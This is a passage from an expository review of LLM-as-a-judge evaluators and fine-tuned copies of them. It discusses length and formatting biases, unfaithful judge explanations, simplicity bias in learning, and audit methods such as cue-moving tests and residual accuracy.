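A list of principles can be much more complex than it looks. A program can count words, but it takes a language model to decide which answer is more truthful or more polite. A principle such as "choose the more accurate answer" might reproduce nearly every verdict of a good judge, but applying it would be the hard part. High agreement with a readable rule is evidence that the evaluator is simple only if the rule is also simple to apply.

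Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, do the same for judges that label requests as harmful or harmless. Their method, GloVE, starts from explanations of single verdicts that give reasons for and against each one. For example, one judge called a question about cutting the heads off fish harmful *because* of distressing imagery *despite* the culinary context. GloVE then merges similar reasons into general rules and checks that each rule covers the cases it came from.

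GloVE's concept-based rules matched 71 to 98% of the verdicts of one judge, Granite Guardian, across seven datasets, compared with 22 to 71% for a baseline whose rules used individual words. This advantage mostly disappeared with another judge, Llama Guard. On OpenAI's moderation data, the word-based rules matched 68% of the verdicts, more than GloVE's 57%.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find their rules without asking a language model to guess at reasons. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the numerical representation of a text into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature then gets a short description so that people can interpret it. Across seven datasets, the paper attributes most of the preference signal to a small number of features. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human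 preferences*, put the number at five to ten and gave examples such as several paragraphs under headings.

These datasets mostly record human preferences, so people's choices can be fairly predictable too. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, a regression on 29,347 PRISM ratings that compares answers to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after controlling for eleven other features, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen. Lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation, and refusals or disclaimers subtracted 2.14.

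Those features explain less of the variation in ratings than the size of the length effect might suggest. Model identity and answer position accounted for 19.5% of the variation, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. A statistical model fitted to some participants correctly ordered 65.8% of other participants' pairs.

When we test how well surface features alone predict a judge's verdicts, we also need to test how well they predict human preferences, just as we need the human rate when we count how often a judge picks the longer answer. If length and formatting predict 72% of a judge's verdicts and 70% of human preferences on the same pairs, the judge is hardly more superficial than the people.

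### Why a judge's own reasons are no substitute

Judges' written explanations can leave out something that changed the verdict, so reading them can't replace predicting verdicts from surface features, though it would be much easier. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added invented labels to pairs of answers, such as dates of 1950 and 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. For each of six judges, they recorded how much more often the first answer won when it had the newer date, and how often the written reason mentioned the date. The test used 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts.

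On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when the label made it the newer one, but its reasons never mentioned the date. Claude 3 Haiku's choices on the creative texts shifted by 71 points, also with no mention of the date. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons on the factual questions, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On the creative texts, their verdicts shifted by about 30 points, and they mentioned the date in 0% and 5% of cases.

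Some of the shift is defensible, since a factual answer from 1950 may be out of date. This is a weaker defence for stories, and it doesn't explain why the judges' explanations omit the date. The prompt asked for a concise justification, which left little room to list every influence. The judges are also older models, and newer ones may report more. Still, someone reading only GPT-4o's explanations would have concluded that dates didn't affect its verdicts.

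People's explanations have a similar gap. In the PRISM data, Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that the reasons participants gave for a choice were linked to how helpful or factual they had found the answer (a standardised association of 0.55), but hardly to its length (0.03). A person can sincerely report choosing an answer because it was informative when its length helped create that impression. The same may be true of a judge that writes "more thorough", and its explanation alone can't show whether the answer was thorough or just long.

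### Features that only accompany quality

A surface-only model has the opposite weakness. It finds every feature that goes along with the verdicts, including those the judge never uses. Suppose the model in the invented example used only length and predicted that the longer answer would win, which was right for 72 of 100 pairs. Two very different judges could produce this result:

- One always picks the better answer and ignores length. The better answer happens to be longer in 72 of the pairs.
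- The other ignores quality. It picks the longer answer unless the shorter one is more cheerful, which happens in 28 of the pairs.

The surface-only model scores 72% on both. If cheerfulness is unrelated to length and the second judge's choices are unrelated to quality, that judge picks the better answer in only about 60 pairs, so checking its verdicts against reference labels would expose it. This check would help less with a judge that reads the easy answers carefully but chooses by length on the hard ones, because its accuracy could still be high.

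Surface features can sway a judge even when they predict its verdicts poorly, as the padding test on Llama 3.3 70B showed. A single weight on length can also average out to nearly zero if a judge rewards extra detail in one kind of question and penalizes it in another.

Predicting verdicts from surface features is a good way to find features the judge may use, but only a test that separates a feature from quality can show that the judge does use it.

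## Why a trained copy tends to learn the simplest rule that fits

Like a surface-only model, a trained copy can learn any feature that correlates with the judge's verdicts, so several rules may fit its training data. Which of these rules it learns depends on how neural networks train. Learning theory gives a rough estimate of how many verdicts a copy needs to match its judge.

### How many verdicts are enough

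Suppose there is a finite list $H$ of candidate rules, each of which names a winner for every pair, and at least one of them reproduces all of the judge's verdicts. The copy can be any rule on the list that fits the training verdicts without error. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, prove that it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

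training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the copy will then disagree with the judge on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new pairs.

To prove the formula, we call a rule bad if it disagrees with the judge on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all pairs. A bad rule fits one random training pair with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it fits all $m$ with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all $m$ pairs is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring this bound to be at most $\delta$ gives the formula.

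A surface-only model with five features and sixteen possible weights for each has $16^5 = 2^{20}$ possible rules, or about a million, so $\ln|H|$ is 13.9. For 5% error and 99% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 4.6, so the developer needs $(13.9 + 4.6)/0.05$, or about 370 verdicts. At four cents per judgment, the price of *JudgeLM*'s training data, they would cost about 15 dollars.

Doubling the number of candidate rules adds only 14 to the number of verdicts needed. Each extra bit needed to write the rule down therefore requires 14 more verdicts, and a rule of 1,000 bits needs about 14,000. Real-valued weights make the number of candidate rules infinite, but Schapire and Mittal show that the number of verdicts needed depends on how many different ways the rules can label the training pairs. A rule such as "the first answer wins if it is at least $t$ words longer" has a version for every $t$,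 but if we sort $m$ pairs by their difference in length, the cutoff can fall in only $m+1$ places.

A rule can rarely fit a judge's verdicts perfectly, because even the 2026 judges in the swap test changed 2 to 9% of their verdicts when given the same prompt again. A standard extension of the bound doesn't assume a perfect fit, and instead limits the gap between a rule's error on the training pairs and its error on new ones. For the same million rules, keeping that gap within five percentage points takes about 3,800 verdicts, which is ten times as many but still a modest number.

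The bound also assumes that the new pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so it does not cover data in which the longer answer has stopped being the better one.

### Verdicts that no efficient learner could copy

Having enough examples doesn't guarantee that a computer can find the rule in a reasonable time. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) shows this using public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, so an eavesdropper can produce any number of examples of correct decryption by pairing encrypted messages with their originals. The decryption rule is short for whoever holds the private key. An algorithm that could learn such rules efficiently from examples would let the eavesdropper read everybody's messages.

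Kearns and Valiant proved that an efficient method for learning all logical formulas of moderate size could break the RSA cryptosystem, even if its predictions were only slightly better than a coin flip. The same is true of methods for learning finite automata or shallow threshold circuits, which are a simplified form of neural network. So if breaking RSA is hard, there are short rules that no efficient learner can learn, however many examples it gets.

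A judge could in principle follow such a rule. If it chose the first answer whenever the last bit of a decrypted message was 1, its verdicts would look random to any copy. But the theorem only rules out a method that learns *every* rule in these classes from *every* distribution of examples, so many particular rules are still easy to learn. Valiant had already found efficient methods for some of them in 1984. One class consists of rules that require several conditions at once, such as "longer, with headings and without a refusal". Another consists of rules built from clauses with at most $k$ features each, where the running time grows as $n^k$ for $n$ features. A judge driven by a handful of surface features is easy to copy in this sense, since with 20 features and clauses of two, $n^k$ is only 400.

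None of this makes quality easier to learn. If a judge compares mathematical proofs and always picks the longer one, a model can learn to copy it almost perfectly from a few hundred verdicts, but checking whether a proof is correct remains as hard as before. The $\varepsilon$ in the bound measures disagreement with the judge, not with the reference labels.

### When several rules fit

The bound holds for any rule that fits the training data, so it can't predict which one a network will learn when there are several. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to test which one networks learn. They counted a feature as simpler if the boundary between the two classes needed fewer straight pieces. In their main synthetic dataset, each example was a list of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to predict the class perfectly. The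 simplest number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separated the classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated over five bands, so separating them took four cuts.

To see which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the class. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the one simple feature, but didn't change when they shuffled all 49 complex features together. The result was the same with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the simple one was removed.

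In a version with images, each example had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero always paired with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

Choosing the simple feature did not lower these networks' test accuracy, but it did in another experiment. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple number so that it could predict only 95% of the labels, while the complex numbers still predicted all of them. The networks again used only the simple number and got about 95% of the test examples right. A search over the training settings did not change this.

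They also found that a network could be highly confident when the complex features contradicted the simple one. If a copy behaves the same way, low confidence won't reveal its mistakes on pairs where the longer answer is worse.

Shah and colleagues only conjecture that these results hold more widely, and Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the early evidence came from specially constructed datasets. Morwani and colleagues proved a similar result for a broader class of data, though only for very wide networks with a single hidden layer and features that are independent of one another within each class. They also found that networks trained on real photographs used a small part of the available information, even though a second network could classify well from what the first ignored.

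Other work suggests the bias is less absolute. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), simple features predicted the label only within certain subgroups, and the networks also kept using complex features. The paper compares the result to a decision tree with several levels. This setup is probably closer to real verdicts, which may depend on length for some pairs and on content for others.

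The features a network learns also depend on the training method and on how strong each feature is in the data, as well as on the feature's form. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, the classic way to train a network, with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes a network learn different features at a more even pace. The task was to recognise digits in images that also contained a misleading pixel. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent did better because it favoured the more dominant feature, which was the digit. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent favoured the pixel instead, and Muon did better. According to a theoretical analysis in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a network learns a misleading feature faster than the real one early in training if the misleading feature is common and strong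 enough.

### What is simple for a language model

A trained copy usually starts from a language model that already represents a great deal about text, so the features that are simple for it may not be the ones a short program can measure.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested this by training language models to recognise grammatical sentences. They built datasets in which a shortcut predicted grammaticality. In some, for example, the grammatical sentences were longer. They then varied the share of counterexamples, such as long sentences with a grammatical error, from none to half of the data, and recorded how many a model needed before it dropped the shortcut.

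The easier the real feature was to extract compared with the shortcut, the smaller the share of counterexamples a model tended to need before it used the real feature. The correlation was between −0.50 and −0.82 for the four pretrained models (BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2), which are all much smaller than today's leading models. When the real feature was at least as easy to extract as the shortcut, the models used it even if the training data gave them no reason to prefer it. When it was much harder to extract, they followed the shortcut until the evidence against it was strong.

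*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a recent project from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports the same competition in newer models. A model is trained on data in which two features always occur together, such as Spanish text that is always code and English text that is always prose. Testing it on Spanish prose and English code then shows which feature it has learned, which in this case was the language. The project compared 37 features in 663 combinations and gave each feature a strength, much like a chess rating. These ratings predicted which feature the model would learn in 92.4% of the combinations, including some that were not used to calculate the ratings.

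Being in Spanish was one of the strongest features of a text, while falsehoods, flattery and harmful advice were among the weakest. In one test, a model trained on data that tied tone to truthfulness had to classify a text with a flat tone in which every sentence was absurdly false, and it went by the tone. This is a problem for copies of judges, because accuracy is a large part of what makes an answer good. In a smaller check, reward models followed the same ranking of features.

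A larger model did somewhat better on the weak features, especially harmfulness. When the researchers fine-tuned the model, naming the intended feature in the prompt also helped in most cases. That would favour a fine-tuned judge, whose prompt can state the criteria, over a reward model, which gets no criteria. The results are preliminary. The author gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct and thinks at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong.

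### Counting the cost in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the preference for simple rules into something that can be calculated. Imagine sending a list of verdicts to someone who already has the answers. We could first send a rule for predicting the verdicts and then the information needed to correct its mistakes. A short rule is cheap to send but may need many corrections. For a rule $p$ and a dataset $\mathcal{D}_N$ of $N$ examples, the total cost is

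$$\mathcal{J}(p,\mathcal{D}_N) = L(p) + \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_N} -\log_2 p(y \mid x).$$

$L(p)$ is the length of the rule in bits. The sum is the length of its errors, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the rule gives the actual verdict $y$ on the pair $x$. The theory is that a neural network behaves roughly as if it chose the rule with the lowest total.

Suppose a length shortcut matches 75% of a judge's verdicts and a quality rule matches 90%, and each gives its predictions exactly that much confidence. The shortcut costs 0.42 bits for every verdict it gets right and 2 bits for every one it gets wrong, which averages 0.81 bits. The quality rule averages 0.47, so it saves 0.34 bits per verdict. If the quality rule is 5,000 bits longer than the shortcut, it pays off after

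$$\frac{5{,}000}{0.3423} \approx 14{,}600$$

verdicts. The table gives the totals in bits, leaving out the length of the shortcut, which would add the same amount to both columns.

| Training verdicts | Shortcut | Quality rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,056 | 7,345 |
| 14,600 | 11,845 | 11,847 |
| 50,000 | 40,564 | 28,450 |

The break-even point rises steeply as the shortcut matches more of the verdicts. If the shortcut matches 85% of them, the quality rule needs about 35,500 verdicts to make up for its extra length. At 89% it needs about 162,000, more than either *JudgeLM* or PayPal's copy had. If the two rules match equally many verdicts, the quality rule saves nothing, so it never makes up for its extra length.

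Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of coloured handwritten digits. A small network had to tell whether each digit was below five. The digit's shape always determined the right answer, while its colour matched the label 75% of the time. With little data the network relied on colour, and with more data it switched to shape.

To predict when this would happen, they needed the length of each rule. They estimated it by training a network on the feature alone and adding up the excess errors it made on new examples before it finished learning. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all versions of the experiment.

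The result is strong, but the setting was narrow. The images were small, the network had only two hidden layers, and the theory compares rules that use entirely separate features. Real networks can mix them, and even in this experiment the switch was gradual. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens complex rules, because the model has already learned part of them. This fits the findings of Lovering and colleagues, but it also means nobody knows how long the rule "choose the better answer" is for a current language model, and the 5,000 bits in the example is an invented figure.

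### What more data does

In the worked example, a copy trained on more data learns the quality rule instead of the shortcut. The judge's verdicts mostly track quality, so the quality rule predicts them better, and each extra verdict adds to its advantage.

If the two percentages are swapped, the length shortcut matches 90% of the verdicts and the quality rule 75%, so the shortcut is both shorter and more accurate. After 100,000 verdicts it leads by about 39,000 bits, and each further verdict adds another 0.34 bits. More data makes the copy rely more firmly on length, which lowers the training loss because the judge's own verdicts follow length. With either set of percentages, a developer who measures only agreement with the judge will see it improve with more data.

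With unlimited data, a copy that can represent any rule learns whatever predicts the verdicts best, which is the judge's own behaviour, biases included. More data can therefore make a good copy worse at picking the better answer. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in the 80% of pairs where the difference is clear and the longer one in the 20% that are close, and that length is unrelated to quality in the close pairs. A copy that always picked the better answer would match 90% of the verdicts, because it would agree with the judge on half of the close pairs by chance. A copy that switched to length on close pairs would match every verdict but pick the better answer only 90% of the time. If describing that switch takes 5,000 extra bits, including it shortens the total description of the rule and the verdicts only after about 10,700 verdicts. With fewer verdicts, a copy that had learned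 the simpler rule would pick the better answer more often than its judge.

Marty and colleagues observed this kind of decline in a second experiment. The digit's shape now predicted only 85% of the labels. Colour and a small watermark together predicted all of them, but the network had to memorise 100 watermarks to use this rule. With a moderate amount of data, the network relied on shape. With a lot of data, it switched to the watermarks, which would be useless on images with new watermarks. They conclude that limiting the data can sometimes protect a model from complex but unreliable rules. This is hard to apply in practice, because a developer would need to know where the good range begins and ends.

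When length and quality agree on nearly every training pair, collecting more such pairs helps very little. The developer needs counterexamples, pairs on which the two rules disagree. Suppose the quality rule matches every verdict but is 5,000 bits longer than the shortcut, and the shortcut fails only on the counterexamples. By the same calculation, the developer needs about 1,100 counterexamples in a set of 10,000 verdicts, or 11%, but only about 560 in a set of 100,000, or 0.6%. The number needed halves, while the share falls by a factor of twenty. Similarly, the Redwood project found that the number of counterexamples it added to its training data mattered, not their share.

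*JudgeLM* did worse than guessing on pairs where the wrong answer looks better. GPT-4, whose verdicts it learned to copy, chose correctly on most of those pairs, so judging by appearance probably wasn't the best description of GPT-4's verdicts in general. But *JudgeLM* may have seen few training pairs in which appearance and quality conflicted, and it would then have had little to gain from learning the difference. This is a guess from the theory, and testing it would take experiments on trained judges in which researchers control how often appearance and quality agree.

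## Testing what a trained copy has learned

A developer can test whether a copy has learned a shortcut, such as favoring longer answers, by measuring its agreement with the judge separately on pairs where the longer answer won and pairs where it lost. Overall agreement isn't enough to detect the shortcut. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer in 700 of 1,000 pairs, and a copy matches 90% of its verdicts. The copy may match 99% of the verdicts on those 700 pairs and only 69% on the other 300. Another copy could match 90% in both groups and get the same overall score. If the longer answer loses in 700 of 1,000 new pairs, the first copy would match 78% of the verdicts, while the second would still match 90%.

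The developer can split the agreement rate this way without collecting new verdicts. The lower figure may partly reflect inconsistency in the judge. If a judge usually prefers the longer answer in a pair but happens to pick the shorter one, the pair is counted among the 300, and no copy can predict that chance verdict. If the judge repeats only 70% of its verdicts on those pairs, 69% agreement may be about the best any copy can do. The developer should therefore send the 300 prompts to the judge again before attributing the lower figure to length.

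### Restricting the input and moving the cue

Xu and Gao (2026) describe a more systematic set of tests in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. They study judges that read the record of an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and name the step where it went wrong. A judge should find that step by checking the steps against one another, but a surface feature, which Xu and Gao call a cue, may also reveal it.

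To look for cues, they give a simple predictor only part of the input and count how often it finds the labelled step. For a run with steps $x_1, \dots, x_T$, most of their predictors score each step separately and pick the highest:

$$\hat{Y}_{\text{local}} = \arg\max_{1 \le t \le T} s(x_t, t, T).$$

The scorer $s$ gets the text of one step, its position $t$ and the number of steps $T$, so it can't compare steps. If it still finds the labelled step, a judge could get a high score without comparing steps. A surface-only model provides the same kind of test for pairs of answers.

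A successful predictor proves that a cue exists, but the judge may not use it. To find out, Xu and Gao move the cue and leave the error where it was. Let $f(X)$ be the judge's answer on run $X$, $c(X)$ the step that the cue points to, and $\tau$ the edit that moves the cue. The test covers the runs in which the judge originally chose the step with the cue and the edit moved the cue elsewhere. If $D_c$ is the set of these runs, the follow rate is

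$$\mathcal{F} = \Pr\big[f(\tau(X)) = c(\tau(X)) \,\big|\, X \in D_c\big].$$

A rate near 1 means that the judge's answer moves with the cue. A low rate doesn't show that the judge ignores the cue, because moving the cue may shift the answer somewhere other than the cue's new position. Xu and Gao therefore also measure how much accuracy the judge loses and compare this with the accuracy lost by a predictor that has no access to the cue.

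The same test works for a copy that compares two answers. A tester can take 80 pairs in which the copy picked the longer answer, and pad the other answer with repetition until it is longer. If the copy switches to the padded answer in 60 pairs, the follow rate is 0.75. Repetition doesn't improve an answer, so those switches are hard to justify. The tester should also run the original judge on the same 80 pairs. If the judge switches just as often, the fault is the judge's, and the copy has reproduced it faithfully.

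### An experiment with a nearly perfect cue

Xu and Gao's main experiment used 311 runs from Who&When Pro, a benchmark whose creators inject one error into each run of an AI agent. The agent, ALFAgent, does household tasks in a text game, and each run has 30 steps. In one run, it noted at step 7 that the book it needed wasn't in the drawer. The injected error came at step 8, when the agent declared that the book "has been accounted for" and set off to put it on the sofa, a contradiction that a careful judge would notice.

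Each error in the benchmark was injected by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. As an accidental side effect, the agent's written reasoning appears up to and including the faulty step, but not after it. Picking the last step with reasoning, without reading any of the text, therefore finds the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs.

The wording of the steps was a second cue. A simple classifier that scored the words of each step separately found all 311 errors. It still found 98.4% of them after Xu and Gao deleted phrases that recurred across errors, such as "repetitive loop". The classifier may have detected the mistakes themselves or traces of how the benchmark's creators injected them.

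GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's o3 found only 56 to 59% of the errors. Xu and Gao then fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, on the labels. They trained each model twice, with different random seeds, and tested it only on tasks it had not seen in training. All four versions scored between 99.7 and 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1, which would have made them look like excellent judges on a leaderboard.

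DeepSeek V4 Pro moved the cue by writing a sentence of plausible reasoning for every empty step after the error, 6,540 in all. The original text stayed the same, so the faulty step was still the right answer, but the last step with reasoning was now always step 30. In another version, the empty steps all received the same generic sentence, stating that the run continues with the information available.

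| Judge | Original runs (%) | Generic sentence after the error (%) | Task-related reasoning after the error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2 | 54.7 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 51.4 | 50.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 99.7 and 99.7 | 86.5 and 98.4 | 64.0 and 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 100.0 and 99.7 | 70.4 and 40.5 | 2.3 and 0.6 |

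With task-related reasoning added after the error, the fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points, while the untuned ones lost at most 9. The added sentences may themselves have been misleading, but this can't explain much of the difference, because the word classifier, which has no information about where the reasoning stops, also lost only 9 points. The position of the added text mattered too. One of the 1.5B models lost 59 points when the generic sentence came after the error, but lost nothing when Xu and Gao added the same sentence to the steps before the error, which leaves the end of the reasoning in place.

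The follow rate alone would not have shown this, because at most 8.4% of a fine-tuned judge's answers moved to step 30, the new last step with reasoning. The answers that became wrong were all steps after the error, mostly towards the end of the run. The models had evidently learned something about where reasoning stops, but not the exact rule a person would write down.

Both cues fitted the training labels almost perfectly, and a model that used only the wording would probably have lost about as little as the word classifier did. Simplicity bias could plausibly explain why the small model relied almost entirely on the end of the reasoning. The larger model kept about two thirds of its correct answers, so it must have learned something else as well.

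The labels in this experiment came from injected errors rather than a judge's verdicts, so the fine-tuned models were not copies of a judge. A copy can still learn a surface cue in the same way, because training rewards any feature that predicts the labels, whoever supplied them, and a test set from the same source contains the same cue. The size of the drop probably doesn't apply to copies, though. The end of the reasoning predicted 99.7% of the labels, while surface features usually predict a much smaller share of a judge's verdicts, so training rewards a copy more for learning other features. The experiment also covered only one agent, two model sizes and two seeds.

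A failure is also harder to interpret here than in the benchmark. The missing reasoning was an accident of how the benchmark's creators built the data, so relying on it was wrong. If a copy of a judge relies on length, the judge may have done the same. Only running the judge on the altered pairs can show whether the copy learned the shortcut from the judge or developed it on its own.

### Scoring the cases that a surface-only model gets wrong

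Residual accuracy is accuracy on only the cases that the surface-only model gets wrong. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the rule "the longer answer wins" gets 300 verdicts wrong. The uneven copy gets 207 of those right, so its residual accuracy against the judge's verdicts is 69%. A copy that had learned only the length rule would score 0% on those pairs, and one that guessed would score 50%.

Let $G$, the gains, be the share of all cases that the copy gets right and the surface-only model gets wrong, and let $L$, the losses, be the reverse. If $\mathcal{A}(f)$ is the accuracy of the copy and $\mathcal{A}(h)$ that of the surface-only model, then

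$$\mathcal{A}(f) - \mathcal{A}(h) = G - L, \qquad \text{residual accuracy} = \frac{G}{1 - \mathcal{A}(h)}.$$

In the example, $G$ is 20.7% and $L$ is 0.7%. Their difference of 20 points is the copy's 90% minus the rule's 70%.

The test needs a surface-only model that makes enough mistakes. On the ALFAgent runs, the word classifier made none and the rule about the last step with reasoning made only one, which left almost nothing on which to measure residual accuracy. The test was more useful on AFTraj, a set of 163 failed agent runs. A classifier that saw the words of only one turn at a time was right on 82 runs. GPT-4.1 was also right on 82, but only 36 of those were runs that the classifier got right. The other 46 were among the 81 runs that the classifier missed, which gives GPT-4.1 a residual accuracy of 57%. It could therefore find many errors that the wording of a single turn didn't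 reveal.

High residual accuracy can also make a judge look better than it is. In a set of 168 video-agent runs, GPT-4.1 found 60% of the errors missed by a baseline that always guessed the final step. But it missed 39 errors that the baseline got right, and its overall accuracy was 7 points lower. Xu and Gao therefore recommend reporting a judge's losses relative to the baseline along with its gains.

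The tie on AFTraj also depended on the mix of cases. The word classifier scored 66% on injected errors, against GPT-4.1's 48%, but only 20% on the agents' natural failures, against GPT-4.1's 55%. These differences cancelled out because about two thirds of the test set was injected. With more natural failures in the set, GPT-4.1 would have clearly done better. Some of the contrast between injected and natural failures may be due to subject matter, since every coding failure in the set was injected.

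Developers can calculate a copy's residual accuracy against the judge's verdicts or against reference labels. Comparison with the verdicts measures how much of the judge's behaviour the copy has learned beyond surface features. Only comparison with reference labels can show whether the copy picks the better answer when the worse one looks better. *JudgeLM*'s accuracy of 23 to 47% on pairs where the wrong answer looks better is close to this second measurement, and it is very poor.

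### Fine-tuned judges outside their training format

Huang and colleagues tested four fine-tuned judges in 2024. *JudgeLM* and Prometheus were trained on GPT-4's evaluations, PandaLM on GPT-3.5's, and Auto-J on labels from people.

Prometheus had learned to score single answers. On its own test set, its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's stored scores, compared with 0.74 for a later version of GPT-4. When it had to choose between two answers on *JudgeLM*'s test set, it matched 25% of the labels. It matched 54% when it scored the two answers separately and the researchers compared the scores. *JudgeLM* had learned to compare answers, and its correlation on Prometheus's scoring task was only 0.40. None of the four models had been trained to judge conversations with more than one turn. On these, they were right 49 to 55% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

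An ordinary judge's verdicts depend on its prompt as well as its model, but changing the prompt made little difference to the fine-tuned judges. Auto-J was 58.3% accurate at spotting false answers when the prompt asked specifically about factual accuracy, and 59.6% with its ordinary prompt. When the prompt asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both kept to their trained output format.

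Huang and colleagues trained three new models on *JudgeLM*'s data to find out what the data alone could teach. The first was a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdicts as text, and the second was the same model with a classification layer instead. The third was DeBERTa, a classifier about 20 times smaller. They matched 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% of GPT-4's stored verdicts, respectively, so neither the ability to write nor the extra size helped much.

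The three models also agreed with one another more than with the teacher. Huang and colleagues measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The models scored 83 to 85 against each other but only 64 to 65 against a later version of GPT-4. The latter scores understate their agreement with the teacher, because the later version itself matched only 84% of the stored verdicts. Against the stored verdicts, the models scored 68 to 72, still well below their scores against one another.

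Huang and colleagues see this similarity as further evidence that fine-tuning produces a mere classifier. This is plausible, but copies can also resemble each other for a harmless reason. Suppose a judge gives its usual verdict 90% of the time and two copies always predict that verdict. The copies then agree with each other on every pair but with the judge on only 90% of pairs, even though they have learned everything predictable about its verdicts. The poor results on misleading pairs are stronger evidence of a shortcut, since random variation in GPT-4's verdicts can't push a copy below 50%.

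A trained copy can also avoid some of its teacher's mistakes. PandaLM, which was trained on labels from GPT-3.5, matched the human labels in its test set 69% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-3.5. The test may have used a different version of GPT-3.5 from the one that labelled the training data, so PandaLM's lead over its actual teacher is uncertain.

### The decision models of 2026

Typed decision models are a newer case, and a less clear one because their makers mostly haven't disclosed how they trained them. Lukassen and colleagues gave eight of these models the same bias tests as the seven language-model judges. Swapping the order of the answers produced 8 to 24 excess changed verdicts per 100 in the decision models, compared with no more than 6 in any of the 2026 judges.

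The models differed in which position, if any, they favoured. Tev1, which had the largest effect, favoured the second answer, while Solar Decide and D1 favoured the first. Perplexity's Decider changed verdicts in both directions about equally often.

In another test, a sentence after the two answers claimed that 60 to 90% of people preferred the worse one. This test is useful for comparing the Decider and Cloudflare's Clef with Qwen3.8-27B, one of the language-model judges, because both are fine-tuned versions of it.

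| Model | Excess when answers are swapped (95% interval) | Excess with a claimed majority (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B as a judge | 6 (2 to 10) | 6 (3 to 9) |
| Perplexity Decider | 8 (5 to 10) | 26 (22 to 30) |
| Clef | 14 (11 to 17) | 27 (23 to 31) |

The claimed majority changed more than four times as many verdicts in the two decision models as in their base model. The evidence on order is weaker, because Clef's position effect is larger than Qwen's but the Decider's could easily be the same size as Qwen's.

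Fine-tuning is only one possible cause of the difference between Qwen and the decision models. Qwen wrote a short explanation before each verdict, while the decision models returned probabilities without text, and the form of the request also differed. Asking Qwen for a bare verdict on the same prompts would help separate these causes.

The decision models also tend to change their verdicts on the same prompts as the judges, though a changed verdict is not always an error. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a changed verdict, and the estimates for the decision models and the 2026 judges had a correlation of 0.95.

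Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, examined errors directly, using 5,003 human-labeled judgments from seven public benchmarks. For each of two decision models, they took the 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of items, 84 in total, and checked how three inexpensive language-model judges had answered the same items. The judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, in 96.0% of cases, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. They gave the same wrong answer as the Decider in 86.5% of cases, compared with an expected 47.9%.

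Some of these "errors" may be defensible. Most of Jev's errors came from sets with several human raters, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those 72 items. The judges also read rubrics that Rao and Callison-Burch had written, while the raters followed each benchmark's own instructions, so all the models could have missed the same unwritten convention.

The evidence doesn't establish that the decision models inherited these errors from judges that labelled their training data. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed Jev's training data. Perplexity has disclosed part of the Decider's. Of its 626,033 training examples, 530,103 come from a public collection of datasets. The Decider's training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label synthetic examples, but Perplexity doesn't state how many there are. Some copying from a judge therefore seems likely, at least for the Decider, but the shared errors could come from similar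 pretraining data. GPT-5.6 Sol may not be the source of the majority effect, because its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, changed only about 1 verdict in 100 when the prompt claimed a majority.

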